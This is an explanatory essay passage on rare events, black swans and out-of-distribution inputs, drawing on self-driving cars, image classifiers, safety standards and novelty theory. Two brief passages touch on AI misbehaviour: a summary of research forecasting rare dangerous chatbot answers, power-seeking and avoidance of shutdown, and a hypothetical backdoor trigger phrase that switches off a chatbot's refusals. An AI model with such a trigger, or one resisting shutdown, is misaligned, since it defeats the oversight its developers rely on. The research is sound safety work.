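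The two cars have the same record before the repairs begin, but they differ in their Good–Turing count, the number of kinds of problem that have appeared exactly once. That number is almost certainly zero for the car with 100 kinds of problem and about 990 for the car with 100,000. A count of 990 in a billion miles is one per 1.01 million miles, which is the rate of surprises that remains after the repairs. A company can therefore use its own log to find out whether further driving and fixing is likely to help. If most of the problems in the log have occurred only once, it probably won't help much.

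Koopman left open whether the real world has a heavy tail of surprises. His slide on the subject has a question mark in its title, and in a blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote only that such a tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by this process. He also allowed that engineers can generalise from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situation.

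The example's arithmetic assumes that each repair removes only one kind. If teaching a car about a horse on the road also makes it safer around cows and camels, one repair removes several kinds, and the company progresses faster than 1 per cent per billion miles. How far real repairs carry over to other kinds is an empirical question.

Koopman has since become more pessimistic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, which cites news from March 2026, he writes that companies spent tens of billions of dollars before they accepted that they could not catch every rare situation. He adds that a fix may fail even in the situation it was meant for. His example is a school district that tried and failed to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large model turns camera images directly into driving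 decisions, making it hard for engineers to tell which new data would change an unwanted behavior.

In the same article he compares training data with a million lottery tickets. They would give a good estimate of how often people win small prizes but would probably not include a jackpot, the prize that makes people buy tickets. A severe crash is like the jackpot because it is very rare per mile but accounts for much of what people care about. He asks whether companies can catch enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk, and he thinks that is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

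### Beyond the largest observation

When a rare input is an extreme value of a familiar quantity, engineers can estimate how often it will occur from less extreme values. Suppose a harbour has 1,000 days of wave records. The highest wave of the day exceeded 2 metres on one day in 10, 3 metres on one day in 100, and 4 metres on one day in 1,000. Each extra metre makes such a wave ten times rarer, so an engineer might predict a wave above 5 metres on one day in 10,000, even though the records contain none.

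*Extreme value theory* gives conditions under which this kind of extrapolation is reasonable. Averages of large samples tend towards a bell curve, as long as the tails of the individual observations are not too heavy. Similarly, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest values in large samples tends towards one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the frequency falls linearly as the size increases, as it does in the harbour.

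The engineer has to judge which shape applies with little data near the edge, since a thousand days contain only one wave above 4 metres. If the harbour's tail is heavier than the straight line suggests, the 5-metre wave will come sooner, and a 10-metre wave may be a serious possibility.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to a problem AI companies face before releasing a chatbot. A company may test the chatbot on a thousand requests, but the public will send it billions, so a test in which nothing goes wrong shows little about the worst response any user will get.

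A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous answer for each request in a small test set. This gives a continuous measurement for each request, even when a pass-or-fail test would record only passes. They convert the probabilities to a scale that spreads out the very small values, then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to their rarity. They extend the line to forecast the score of the worst request among many thousands.

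To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from samples of up to 90,000. In one comparison, with a hundredfold increase in scale, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested forecasts of choices such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, which were mostly accurate too.

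A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that rough is still more useful than a report that nothing went wrong. Across all the forecasts of the worst request, the average error was closer to a factor of 50. The method underestimated the danger in about a third of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of only the highest, did so in nearly three-quarters.

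Jones and colleagues acknowledge two important limits. With only ten observations, a different test set can produce a noticeably different line. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and did not study what happens when people change what they ask, as real attackers do after seeing what failed. A further limit is that someone has to name the dangerous behaviour before anyone can measure how likely each request is to produce it. The method therefore forecasts how often a foreseen failure will occur, which makes it a method for rare inputs that are expected.

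### Dragon kings

Extrapolating from smaller events to larger ones assumes that the same process produces both. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, thinks this is often false for the very largest events. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) calls extreme events "dragon-kings" when they don't fit the distribution of smaller events because they have causes of their own. He reports finding them in six areas, including the sizes of cities, the energies of earthquakes and epileptic seizures, and long falls in financial markets.

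The stock market is an example. On most days traders buy and sell for many different reasons. In a bubble they start to copy one another and borrow to buy more, and each rise in price attracts more buyers. When prices start to fall, the same feedback pushes them down further. According to *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), a recent restatement of Sornette's position, such crashes stand out as a separate class if one adds up the losses over consecutive losing days instead of looking at each day alone.

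Sornette concludes that estimates based on the frequency of small events may badly understate how often the largest occur, because an additional mechanism produces the largest. He also concludes that this mechanism may give warning. A system often behaves differently as it approaches a tipping point, so an observer who knows the signs can prepare. *Prediction* (2010) presents dragon-kings as a direct refutation of the black swan. It describes the black swan as the view that great events arrive at random and without precursors, so that a great earthquake, for example, starts as a small one and keeps growing.

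Taleb's supporters can reply that this is not quite his view. Under his definition, whether an event is a black swan depends on what an observer expected, and the event may have had warning signs. If Sornette predicts a crash and a pension fund ignores him, the crash is both a dragon-king and, for the fund, a black swan.

The evidence that some extreme events need a special mechanism is open to doubt. An event too large for one fitted distribution might fit another with a heavier tail, and with only a handful of extreme events, it is hard to tell these explanations apart. *Mastering Uncertainty* claims successful predictions of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of large falls in the Chinese stock market, but these are the forecasters' claims about their own record. They would be more persuasive with a count of the failed predictions.

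Even so, Sornette's objection to extrapolation seems right when someone can identify a separate mechanism. Suppose a chatbot has a hidden trigger phrase that switches off its refusals. A request containing the phrase would get a dangerous answer nearly every time, far more often than a forecaster would predict by extrapolating from ordinary requests. Testing a thousand ordinary requests would not reveal the trigger. Someone who looked for triggers inside the model might find it, and that search is closer to Sornette's approach than to statistics on past failures.

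### A stable process and fixed kinds

All of these estimates depend on the sampled process staying the same. McAllester and Ortiz describe the Good–Turing method as an estimate of whether the next item will be new when it comes "from a fixed distribution". If the company collected its 50,000 scenes in Phoenix and then sends its cars to Oslo in January, the figure of 0.8 per cent may still be correct for Phoenix, but it does not apply to Oslo, where the share of unseen kinds could be 10 per cent or 60. Collecting another million scenes in Phoenix would make the Phoenix estimate more precise but would not help to estimate the share in Oslo.

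The company must also use the same rules throughout to sort scenes into kinds. A team that records every person on foot as "pedestrian" will find fewer kinds seen only once than a team that separates children, police officers and people in costume. If the rules change halfway through, the count of 400 combines results from two sets of rules and can't be used for a valid estimate.

Nothing in the calculations shows when either condition fails. After the airport switches to an infrared camera, for example, an estimate based on the old 10,000 photographs will be the same as it was before.

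## What makes an input out-of-distribution, and what makes it a black swan

Photographs from the airport's new infrared camera are out-of-distribution by almost any definition, but researchers disagree about less drastic changes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some count only inputs from new classes, while others also count changes in style, context or domain. Other definitions depend on how probable the input was or whether the model gets it wrong.

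### Possible and impossible inputs

Taken literally, "out-of-distribution" should apply to inputs outside the support of the training distribution. The zoo's black swan would qualify if no black swan had ever lived near the lake.

However, almost nothing may lie outside the support. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even slight Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, gives every possible image a density above zero. Real cameras add noise too. If that noise can be any size, a photograph of an empty runway has a tiny but nonzero chance of coming out as a hospital X-ray, so the X-ray is inside the support.

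An engineer might instead draw the boundary around the training examples, usually by taking their *convex hull*. For dots on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull.

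The airport's photographs have 120,000 dimensions, one for each stored value. If those values were independent, a new photograph would have about a 1 in 26 billion chance of falling within the range of the 10,000 training photographs on every dimension, and an even smaller chance of falling inside the hull. Real pixels are far from independent, so the true chance is larger, but the criterion would still classify nearly every new photograph of an ordinary white swan as out-of-distribution.

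A definition based on origin avoids both problems. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) assumes two distributions, one that supplies the training data and another that the learner never observes during training. Later inputs come from a mixture of the two, and an input is out-of-distribution if it came from the second. The definition is exact, but it depends on where a photograph came from, not what it shows. If the zoo's camera and the airport's camera produced identical pictures of a white swan, only the zoo's would be out-of-distribution.

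Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, treat origin as the right thing to ask about. But an engineer who has only the photograph can at best work out the odds. If p(x) is the density of photograph x under the training distribution, q(x) is its density under the other distribution, and α is the share of photographs that come from the other one, then

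P(other source, given x) = α q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x))

If 1 per cent of photographs come from elsewhere, and this one is 50 times as likely to occur there as at the airport, the chance that it came from elsewhere is about one in three. This calculation requires q, the distribution of photographs from elsewhere, and nobody can specify that distribution for things nobody has thought of.

### Why low density is not strangeness

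Many methods use only p(x) and flag an input if its density is below some threshold, perhaps one chosen so that 95 per cent of the training distribution lies above it. Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, and it seems reasonable that strange inputs should have low density.

A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows why high density doesn't make an input typical. Each sample is a list of 1,000 numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are zero. A sample's distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Each square averages 1, so the sum is usually close to 1,000 and the distance close to 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the centre, although the density there is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at a typical sample.

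Samples almost never fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. At half the usual distance, the density is about 10¹⁶³ times higher, but the volume inside that distance is 10³⁰¹ times smaller, so the probability of landing there is negligible. A list of 1,000 zeros would therefore be a very surprising sample, but a density threshold would classify it as the most normal input possible.

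Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the example of a normal distribution over images with a plain grey image at its centre. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never look like it. They suspected that something similar explained a puzzling result with generative models, which learn to produce new data like their training data. A model trained on photographs of subjects such as frogs, ships and trucks assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its training images, yet it never generated anything resembling a house number.

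They propose testing whether an input's density is close to that of typical samples from the model, so an unusually high density is suspicious too. The test detected several of the troublesome cases, but results varied greatly between models. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the problem to how the models are optimised and reports that it is milder in some more flexible models. If that were the whole explanation, better models might make the density criterion work.

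Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model would not make density a reliable way to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because density depends on how the data is recorded. If a camera records brightness as a number between 0 and 1, and all values are equally common, the density is 1 everywhere. Another camera records the same scenes but stores the square of each number. The 2 per cent of values between 0 and 0.02 are now squeezed between 0 and 0.0004, so their density rises. The density is now 50 where the original value was 0.01, and 0.5 where it was 1.

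Under the *change-of-variables formula* in one dimension, the new density is the old one divided by the rate at which the conversion stretches the scale at that point. Squaring stretches the scale at a rate of 2x, which is 0.02 at the dark end and 2 at the bright end. A third camera that stored square roots would give densities of 0.2 at the dark end and 2 at the bright end. A density threshold could therefore flag the brightest pixels from the squaring camera and the darkest from the square-root camera, even though both record the same scenes and neither conversion loses any information.

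Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that whether something is an anomaly should depend on the thing itself. With unlimited data and a perfect model, a reversible conversion of the data should not change the answer. They show that density violates this principle. Under weak assumptions, such a conversion can make any continuous distribution uniform, roughly by replacing each value with its percentile. Every input then has density 1, so no density threshold can separate anomalies from normal inputs. The test based on typical densities also fails, because every input has the typical density.

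One can also construct a conversion whose densities rank the inputs in almost any chosen order, including one in which the anomalies appear the most normal. Even if the converted data must have the same overall distribution as the original, in two or more dimensions there is still a conversion that swaps the densities of one normal point and one anomalous point.

The paper's example with pixels is not contrived in this way. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours with a volume of 1,000. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, but the white pixels fill a cube with a volume of only 1, so white and black have the same density. A particular dark grey, at one pixel in 10,000, has a tenth of that density. A threshold between the two densities would flag the grey pixels, which a person would barely notice, and pass the white ones, which stand out. Flagging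 the grey pixels makes some sense, since they are the rarest. The equal density of white and black is more telling, because black is about a thousand times as common.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely choose encodings to sabotage their own detectors, but cameras and image-processing software already transform the data in ways that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. A digital photograph is a list of whole numbers, so it has a probability instead of a density, and reversible conversions don't change that probability. But the probability of any exact photograph is minute. To get a useful figure, engineers must group photographs into kinds, and the result depends on the groups they choose.

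A ratio of two densities also stays the same after conversion, because both are divided by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh consider ratios more promising for that reason, but the second density has to be an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. The airport's engineers could make such a guess for escaped birds, but not for a danger they had not imagined, where they would again have no q.

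Even when density works as intended, a low value does not necessarily mean that anything has changed. Li and colleagues note that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, like a swan in a snowstorm at the lake.

### New labels and changed conditions

Much of the research on image classifiers uses labels instead of density to define out-of-distribution inputs. A survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, provides the standard vocabulary. It describes the data by a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is its correct label. In a *semantic shift*, new classes appear, as when a model trained only on photographs of cats and dogs is given a photograph of an aeroplane. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the classes remain the same, as when that model is given cartoons of cats and dogs.

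According to Yang and colleagues, most researchers who work on OOD detection use "out-of-distribution" to mean semantic shift. This is because a model trained only to classify cats and dogs should still recognise a cartoon cat, so rejecting it would be a mistake, but the model can't give the right answer for an aeroplane.

This criterion gives odd results in the airport example. The correct label for a black swan is "swan", which the classifier already knows, so the bird is only a covariate shift. The X-ray is not a new class either, because its correct label is "no swan". If the engineers had trained the classifier to name species and left black swans off the list, the same photograph would be a semantic shift. Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution therefore depends partly on how finely people divided the labels.

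Safety researchers sometimes classify these shifts differently. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) calls an object of an unknown class a "novelty", for example a dog crossing the road when the model has no class for dogs. It reserves "semantic shift" for known objects with unfamiliar attributes or in unfamiliar situations, such as pedestrians in winter clothes or an overturned truck. Yang and colleagues would normally call the truck a covariate shift. Two engineers who both report protection against semantic shift could therefore mean different things.

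Yang and colleagues recognise that the mainstream meaning doesn't suit every purpose. The makers of a medical classifier may want it to reject any scan that departs from the training data, even if the disease is familiar. The survey therefore offers a wider definition, under which an input is out-of-distribution if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. Since a model has no wants, "does not want to" must refer to the people responsible for it, whose purposes determine how much variation it should accept.

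Covariate shift describes a change in a whole distribution, so it can occur even when no single input is out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in how often inputs occur while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Its example is a vision system trained by day and deployed at night. If instead 100 of the 10,000 training photographs had come from night flights, and the airport then moved half its flights to the night, the distribution would still have changed substantially. But a new night photograph need not be out-of-distribution, because the training data already included some.

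### Inputs on which the model fails

Engineers mostly worry about wrong answers, so they could define an out-of-distribution input as one the model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show the appeal of this definition in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They brightened a set of test images that a network had classified with 93.7 per cent accuracy, and accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2 per cent at 3 and 37.9 per cent at 4. These figures do not show where the images stop being in-distribution. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, also found that performance declines gradually as inputs become less like the training data.

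Researchers can call a set of images out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level chosen in advance. With a limit of 50 per cent, only the brightest set would count as out-of-distribution, while with a limit of 90 per cent, all three altered sets would. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition unambiguous, but it applies to sets of images, and a car has to deal with one scene at a time. *OODBench* (2026) similarly uses a drop in performance for commercial models, because their training data are secret and researchers can't compare new inputs with them.

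For single inputs, Guérin and colleagues prefer to drop the comparison with training data. They define a model's *scope* as all the inputs it answers correctly, and call everything else out-of-model-scope. This definition is clear and closer to what matters for safety, but it describes a different property from being out-of-distribution. The airport's classifier got 30 of its 1,000 test photographs wrong, and all 1,000 came from the training distribution. If failure made an input out-of-distribution, those 30 would count, and some would stop counting once the engineers trained a better classifier.

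A model can also be right about an out-of-distribution input. More than a third of the brightest images still got the right answer, and the X-ray would too if the classifier happened to score it 0.02 instead of 0.98. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines "out-of-model-scope" differently, in a way that would exclude such lucky answers. Under this definition, an input is in scope only if the model's internal representation contains the features on which its predictions have been shown to rely.

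Guérin and colleagues also calculated how many of a model's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss. Even when all the out-of-distribution images belonged to new classes, the detector would have missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most of the experiments, because those errors were on in-distribution images. An engineer who wants to prevent errors therefore has to check in-distribution inputs too, wherever the boundary lies.

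### What the designers foresaw

None of these criteria requires anyone to be surprised. The one that comes closest compares an input with the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which a system's maker says it is designed to work. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the ODD from inputs inside it that the model has not learned to handle. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the ODD, while a European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, though the model may not have learned to handle it.

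The ODD records some of what its writers expected, but being outside it doesn't make an input a surprise. The makers of the European car, for example, know that China has road signs. Distinguishing black swans from out-of-distribution inputs requires comparing each situation with the data and, separately, with the designers' expectations.

The table does this for a company that has trained a self-driving car in a desert city where it never snows. A situation is "inside" the training distribution if ordinary driving in that city during data collection could have produced it, even if it didn't. This applies the support criterion to kinds of situation instead of exact images, so camera noise doesn't matter, but someone still has to choose the kinds. A situation is "foreseen" if the designers considered it and allowed for it. If they considered it but assumed it would never happen, it counts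 as unforeseen.

| | Foreseen by the designers | Not foreseen by the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training distribution | A dust storm. The company has recordings of several, and the car slows down. | An overturned lorry has spilled large mirrors, which reflect an empty road. All the parts are familiar, but nobody recorded or considered the combination. |
| Outside the training distribution | Snow. The company has no recordings of it and keeps the car in places where it doesn't fall. | A new crossing signal, of a design that did not exist when the company collected its data. Nobody told the company about it. |

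Only cases in the right-hand column can become black swans, and only if the consequences are serious. If the car stops in front of the mirrors and waits for help, the company logs a puzzling but minor incident. If it drives through them at full speed and kills somebody standing behind them, the crash is a black swan relative to the designers' expectations. The new signal could likewise cause a needless stop or a fatal collision.

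Snow is a clear example of an out-of-distribution input that isn't a black swan. Images of snow differ from anything in the autonomous car's training data, and the car might drive terribly in snow, but its designers know what snow is. Lohn mentions their precaution of limiting autonomous vehicles to sunny, dry places as a way to reduce exposure to conditions the vehicles can't handle. If a manager ignored the restriction and sent the car to the snowy mountains, a crash there would be serious and out-of-distribution, but it wouldn't be a black swan, because the restriction was meant to prevent that kind of accident.

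Most out-of-distribution inputs cause no harm. If snow is new to a self-driving car that takes ten images a second, an hour of snow produces 36,000 out-of-distribution images. Even if that hour ended in a disaster nobody had planned for, nearly all of those images would have passed without incident. An unfamiliar style of shopfront in the next town may also be out-of-distribution, but it doesn't change how the car should drive.

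The overturned lorry of mirrors shows that a black swan can come from inside the training distribution. Some lorries in the city carry mirrors, and lorries sometimes overturn, so the process that supplied the training data could have produced this scene on any working day, but it never did. Such gaps are unavoidable because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a scene (rain, a cyclist, roadworks and so on), there are about a million possible combinations, and a collection of 50,000 scenes can include at most 5 per cent of them. Many of the missing combinations are too improbable to matter, but the designers can't have considered each of the rest individually.

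A Good–Turing estimate from the company's records would have included the mirrors in its total probability of unseen events, but not the new signal, which appeared after data collection ended. The two events are equally surprising to the designers, but the distinction between inside and outside the distribution is still useful because more driving in the old conditions could have revealed only the mirrors.

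### A storm above the design limit

Real cases are often less tidy than the table's examples. Hodge and colleagues list rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated among the causes of covariate shift. The desert company, for example, might have recorded rain of up to 40 millimetres an hour and designed the car for up to 50. A storm could then bring 90, causing the camera to miss a pedestrian and the car to hit her.

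This case is hard to assign to a row. The city's climate can produce such a storm, so by the support criterion it is inside the training distribution. Its density is low, but whatever threshold the company picks, many harmless showers with low density will fall on the other side. The pedestrian belongs to a familiar class, so most researchers on OOD detection would not count the storm as out-of-distribution. By the failure criterion it is out-of-distribution for this model, though a better one might have recognised her.

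The column is easier to determine if the company kept good records. The designers may have chosen 50 millimetres because they knew heavier storms occur, and programmed the car to pull over above that limit. In that case they foresaw the storm. If the car kept driving because a rain sensor failed, the remaining question is whether they had allowed for a failed sensor. But they may have chosen 50 because they believed desert rain could never exceed it, and so gave the car no instructions for heavier rain. They would then have dismissed the possibility of such a storm, and the pedestrian's death would be a black swan relative to their expectations.

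Two engineers can disagree about whether 90 millimetres is out-of-distribution and still agree on whether the accident was a black swan, if they agree on what the designers expected. Agreeing on that could be difficult if one designer had warned about heavier storms and the others had overruled her.

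## The baseline: unexpected compared with what

The accident would have surprised the designer's colleagues but not the designer, who had warned about heavier storms, although the storm was the same for all of them. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that nothing is novel "in and of itself", only in comparison with something else.

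An event is a black swan only relative to what someone expected. Under Aven's definition, the user must name the people whose surprise counts, but investigators often compare an accident with a document or a dataset, which is easier to check than a belief. They usually choose from five baselines: the training set, the operational design domain, the designers' list of hazards, the system's operating history, and expert knowledge at large.

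### Five baselines

A training set contains what cameras or other instruments recorded, which can leave out things its owners expect and include things they don't. The desert company's designers knew about snow but had no picture of it. If one of the airport's 10,000 photographs shows a pelican, and the contractor labelled it "no swan", then pelicans are in the training set even though no engineer at the airport knows they visit the lake.

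People write a car's operational design domain (ODD), which sets out the conditions in which the car may drive. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) quotes an engineering standard, SAE J3016, under which an ODD can include restrictions on weather, location, time of day and the kind of road. The ODD does not predict what the car will meet in those conditions, so an event inside the ODD can still surprise the people who wrote it.

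Ryan and McDermid add that the domain in which a model actually works differs from the one its makers wrote down. People describe a domain in phrases such as "city streets", but the model processes arrays of numbers, and its failures follow patterns in those numbers. In their example, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, although the scene fits any ordinary description of a city street. They suggest probing trained models to find their actual domains, but are unsure how feasible this is.

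A list of hazards is closer to what the designers expected, because they wrote it to record what might go wrong. But if an event is missing from the list, an investigator can't tell whether the designers never thought of it or discussed it and left it out as too improbable, unless somebody took minutes.

Operating history grows every day, but like the turkey's, it covers only past conditions, including the size of the operation. Ten years of trouble-free driving by 100 cars is weak evidence about what happens when 4,000 cars run into the same problem at once.

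The widest and vaguest baseline is what any expert knew before the event. It is easy in hindsight to find a warning that fits, so this baseline needs a limit to be usable, such as what a competent engineer would have found in a month of reading and asking around.

### Known and unknown scenarios

An international standard for carmakers, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), builds on the hazard list. Known to engineers as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, it covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, such as a car whose camera works perfectly but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard's term for such a shortcoming, whether in the specification or in the car's performance, is a *functional insufficiency*.

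ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four numbered areas, based on whether the engineers know about the scenario and whether it makes the car behave hazardously. Here are the four areas, with examples for the car from the desert city.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1. An ordinary junction on a clear day. | Area 2. A dust storm, which the engineers know can blind the camera. |
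| Unknown | Area 4. An unfamiliar style of shopfront. | Area 3. The spilled mirrors that reflect an empty road. |

Engineers test the car in the scenarios of area 2. To look for scenarios in area 3, they explore real roads and run long tests with a fleet. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the standard's methods. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, explains that an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known one when engineers find it. Finding the mirrors only moves them from area 3 to area 2, and the engineers still have to improve the car.

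*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One unknown scenario that occurs every week may be worse than a thousand that each occur once a century. The standard also doesn't provide a way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. Instead, it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

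The word "unknown" is also ambiguous. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes area 3 as real-world situations that engineers have not tested. By that definition, snow is unknown to the desert company, even though its designers know what snow does to a road. If "unknown" means that nobody thought of the scenario, snow is known. A company that reports progress on its unknown scenarios should therefore state which meaning it uses, because only a scenario that the designers overlooked or dismissed can lead to a black swan relative to their expectations.

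Such an event can come from area 1 as well as area 3. Engineers may put a scenario in area 1 because the car handles it well in every test, then discover that it becomes hazardous after a change in something they never varied, such as the number of cars.

### New things inside the stated domain

A company can't keep area 3 small just by driving only where it has prepared to drive. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain why in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Many safety-critical systems work in "open worlds", where they will encounter novel objects, vehicles or diseases even inside their operating domain.

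An operational design domain (ODD) can exclude conditions that people can name, such as snow or unpaved roads, but not a vehicle that hasn't been invented yet. If a manufacturer starts selling a new kind of cargo tricycle, the tricycle will appear on streets inside the ODD even though the ODD hasn't changed.

The National Academies conclude that a system in an open world must detect novel things and respond sensibly, and that its makers must keep adapting it. Adapting the car to the tricycle means collecting examples, retraining the perception model and changing how the car plans its path. If that takes six months, the car's baseline stays outdated for six months while it drives among tricycles. ISO 21448 partly provides for such changes. According to Betschinske and colleagues, companies must monitor their cars after release, partly to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was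 accurate.

### Novelty in the world, the observations and the agent

In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) give a mathematical account of novelty with an explicit baseline. They distinguish the state of the world, the observation that a system (the "agent") receives of it, and the agent's internal state. In the airport example, the world is the lake and the runway, the observation is a photograph, and the agent is the classifier.

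Their baseline is Eₜ, the record of every world state the agent has encountered up to time t. This is an outside record, not the agent's memory. They also need a function D that measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and a threshold δ. A state w′ is a *world novelty* if

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in Eₜ

In other words, w′ differs by more than the threshold from even the most similar state in the record. *Observation novelty* is defined the same way, except that D compares sensor readings. *Agent novelty* occurs when the agent can't match an observation to any of its known internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for new things.

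An event can be new in one of these senses and not in the others. Suppose the engineers have retrained the classifier for the infrared camera, and black and white swans look the same in infrared. The zoo's swan is then new in the world but not in the photographs. Boult and colleagues call this *imperceptible novelty*, and the classifier cannot react to it, no matter how good it is. In *faux novelty*, the observation is new but the world is not. For example, a transmission fault can scramble a picture of a runway that the camera has photographed thousands of times.

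With the original colour camera, the black swan is new in both the world and the photograph, but the classifier gives it a score of 0.02 and continues as usual. This is *ignored novelty*. The classifier has no state reserved for new things, so no photograph can be an agent novelty for it. A company's report that its system "did not see anything unusual" may therefore reflect the system's design rather than what happened that day.

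Boult and colleagues measure consequences separately, as *regret*, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. They demonstrate this on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They changed the simulated physics without letting the program adapt. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of each push did not affect the program's performance, though each created a new world. A steady sideways force on the cart worsened performance, because the program then needed to push in the other direction.

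A black swan must have serious consequences, and regret does not measure these. If an earthquake destroys a bridge while a car is crossing it, no action would have helped, so the regret is zero even though people have died. The framework also leaves out the designers' expectations. Snow in the desert city is a world novelty even if they planned for it carefully, because Eₜ contains only what has happened. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that a single task allows infinitely many theories of novelty, depending on the measures and thresholds chosen.

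### How finely, and as of when

The threshold determines how alike two situations must be to count as the same. If D compares photographs pixel by pixel and the threshold is zero, every photograph counts as new, because camera noise changes thousands of the 120,000 values even between two pictures of an empty runway taken a second apart. But if the desert company describes each image only as "a street", almost no image its car records will count as new.

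Chadwick and colleagues describe a simulated mission in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet and its world model limits missile range to 50 kilometres. A missile that flies 51 kilometres is technically new but will probably make no difference. If the range increases much further, the enemy shoots down the jet, and the agent keeps losing aircraft because it doesn't recognise that anything has changed. The useful threshold is the range at which the safe route changes.

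Two situations belong to different kinds if they call for different actions. This rule works well when people know which differences matter, but Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too much about that in advance, because a novel state may affect a task in unpredictable ways.

Expectations also have to be dated, as in Aven's definition, and Boult and colleagues attach the time t to their record for the same reason. Several dates are defensible for an accident. Engineers might freeze a car's design in 2021, receive a warning in 2023 and release the car in 2024, before an accident in 2026. The accident was then unexpected as of the design but not as of the release. The fairest date for judging the people responsible is probably the last one on which they could still have acted. Explaining why the design was wrong requires the date of the design freeze.

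### When nobody can search the training data

Both choices assume that somebody can consult the record. For large models trained on much of the public web, most people cannot, because many developers keep the data secret. Even a developer's own staff would struggle, since one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read 10 trillion words. Software can find exact copies quickly, but it has more trouble finding a paraphrase, a translation or a photograph of the same scene from another angle. Whether those count as "seen" again depends on the threshold.

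If a model can recite a long, unusual passage word for word, the passage was very probably in its training data. If it can't, the passage may still have been there, since models don't retain everything. Dates are more helpful than this kind of test. A model whose training data end in June can't have learned from a report of something that happened in July, although it may have learned from reports of many similar events.

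If the airport replaced its classifier with such a model, the engineers could be nearly certain that its training data included black swans, because the web is full of pictures of them, but they could not establish whether any of those pictures showed one on a runway at dusk. When a developer excuses a large model's failure by calling the input "unseen", outsiders usually can't check the claim.

### The San Francisco power cut

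On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly one-third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions or in the middle of them. The company suspended its service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that the choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

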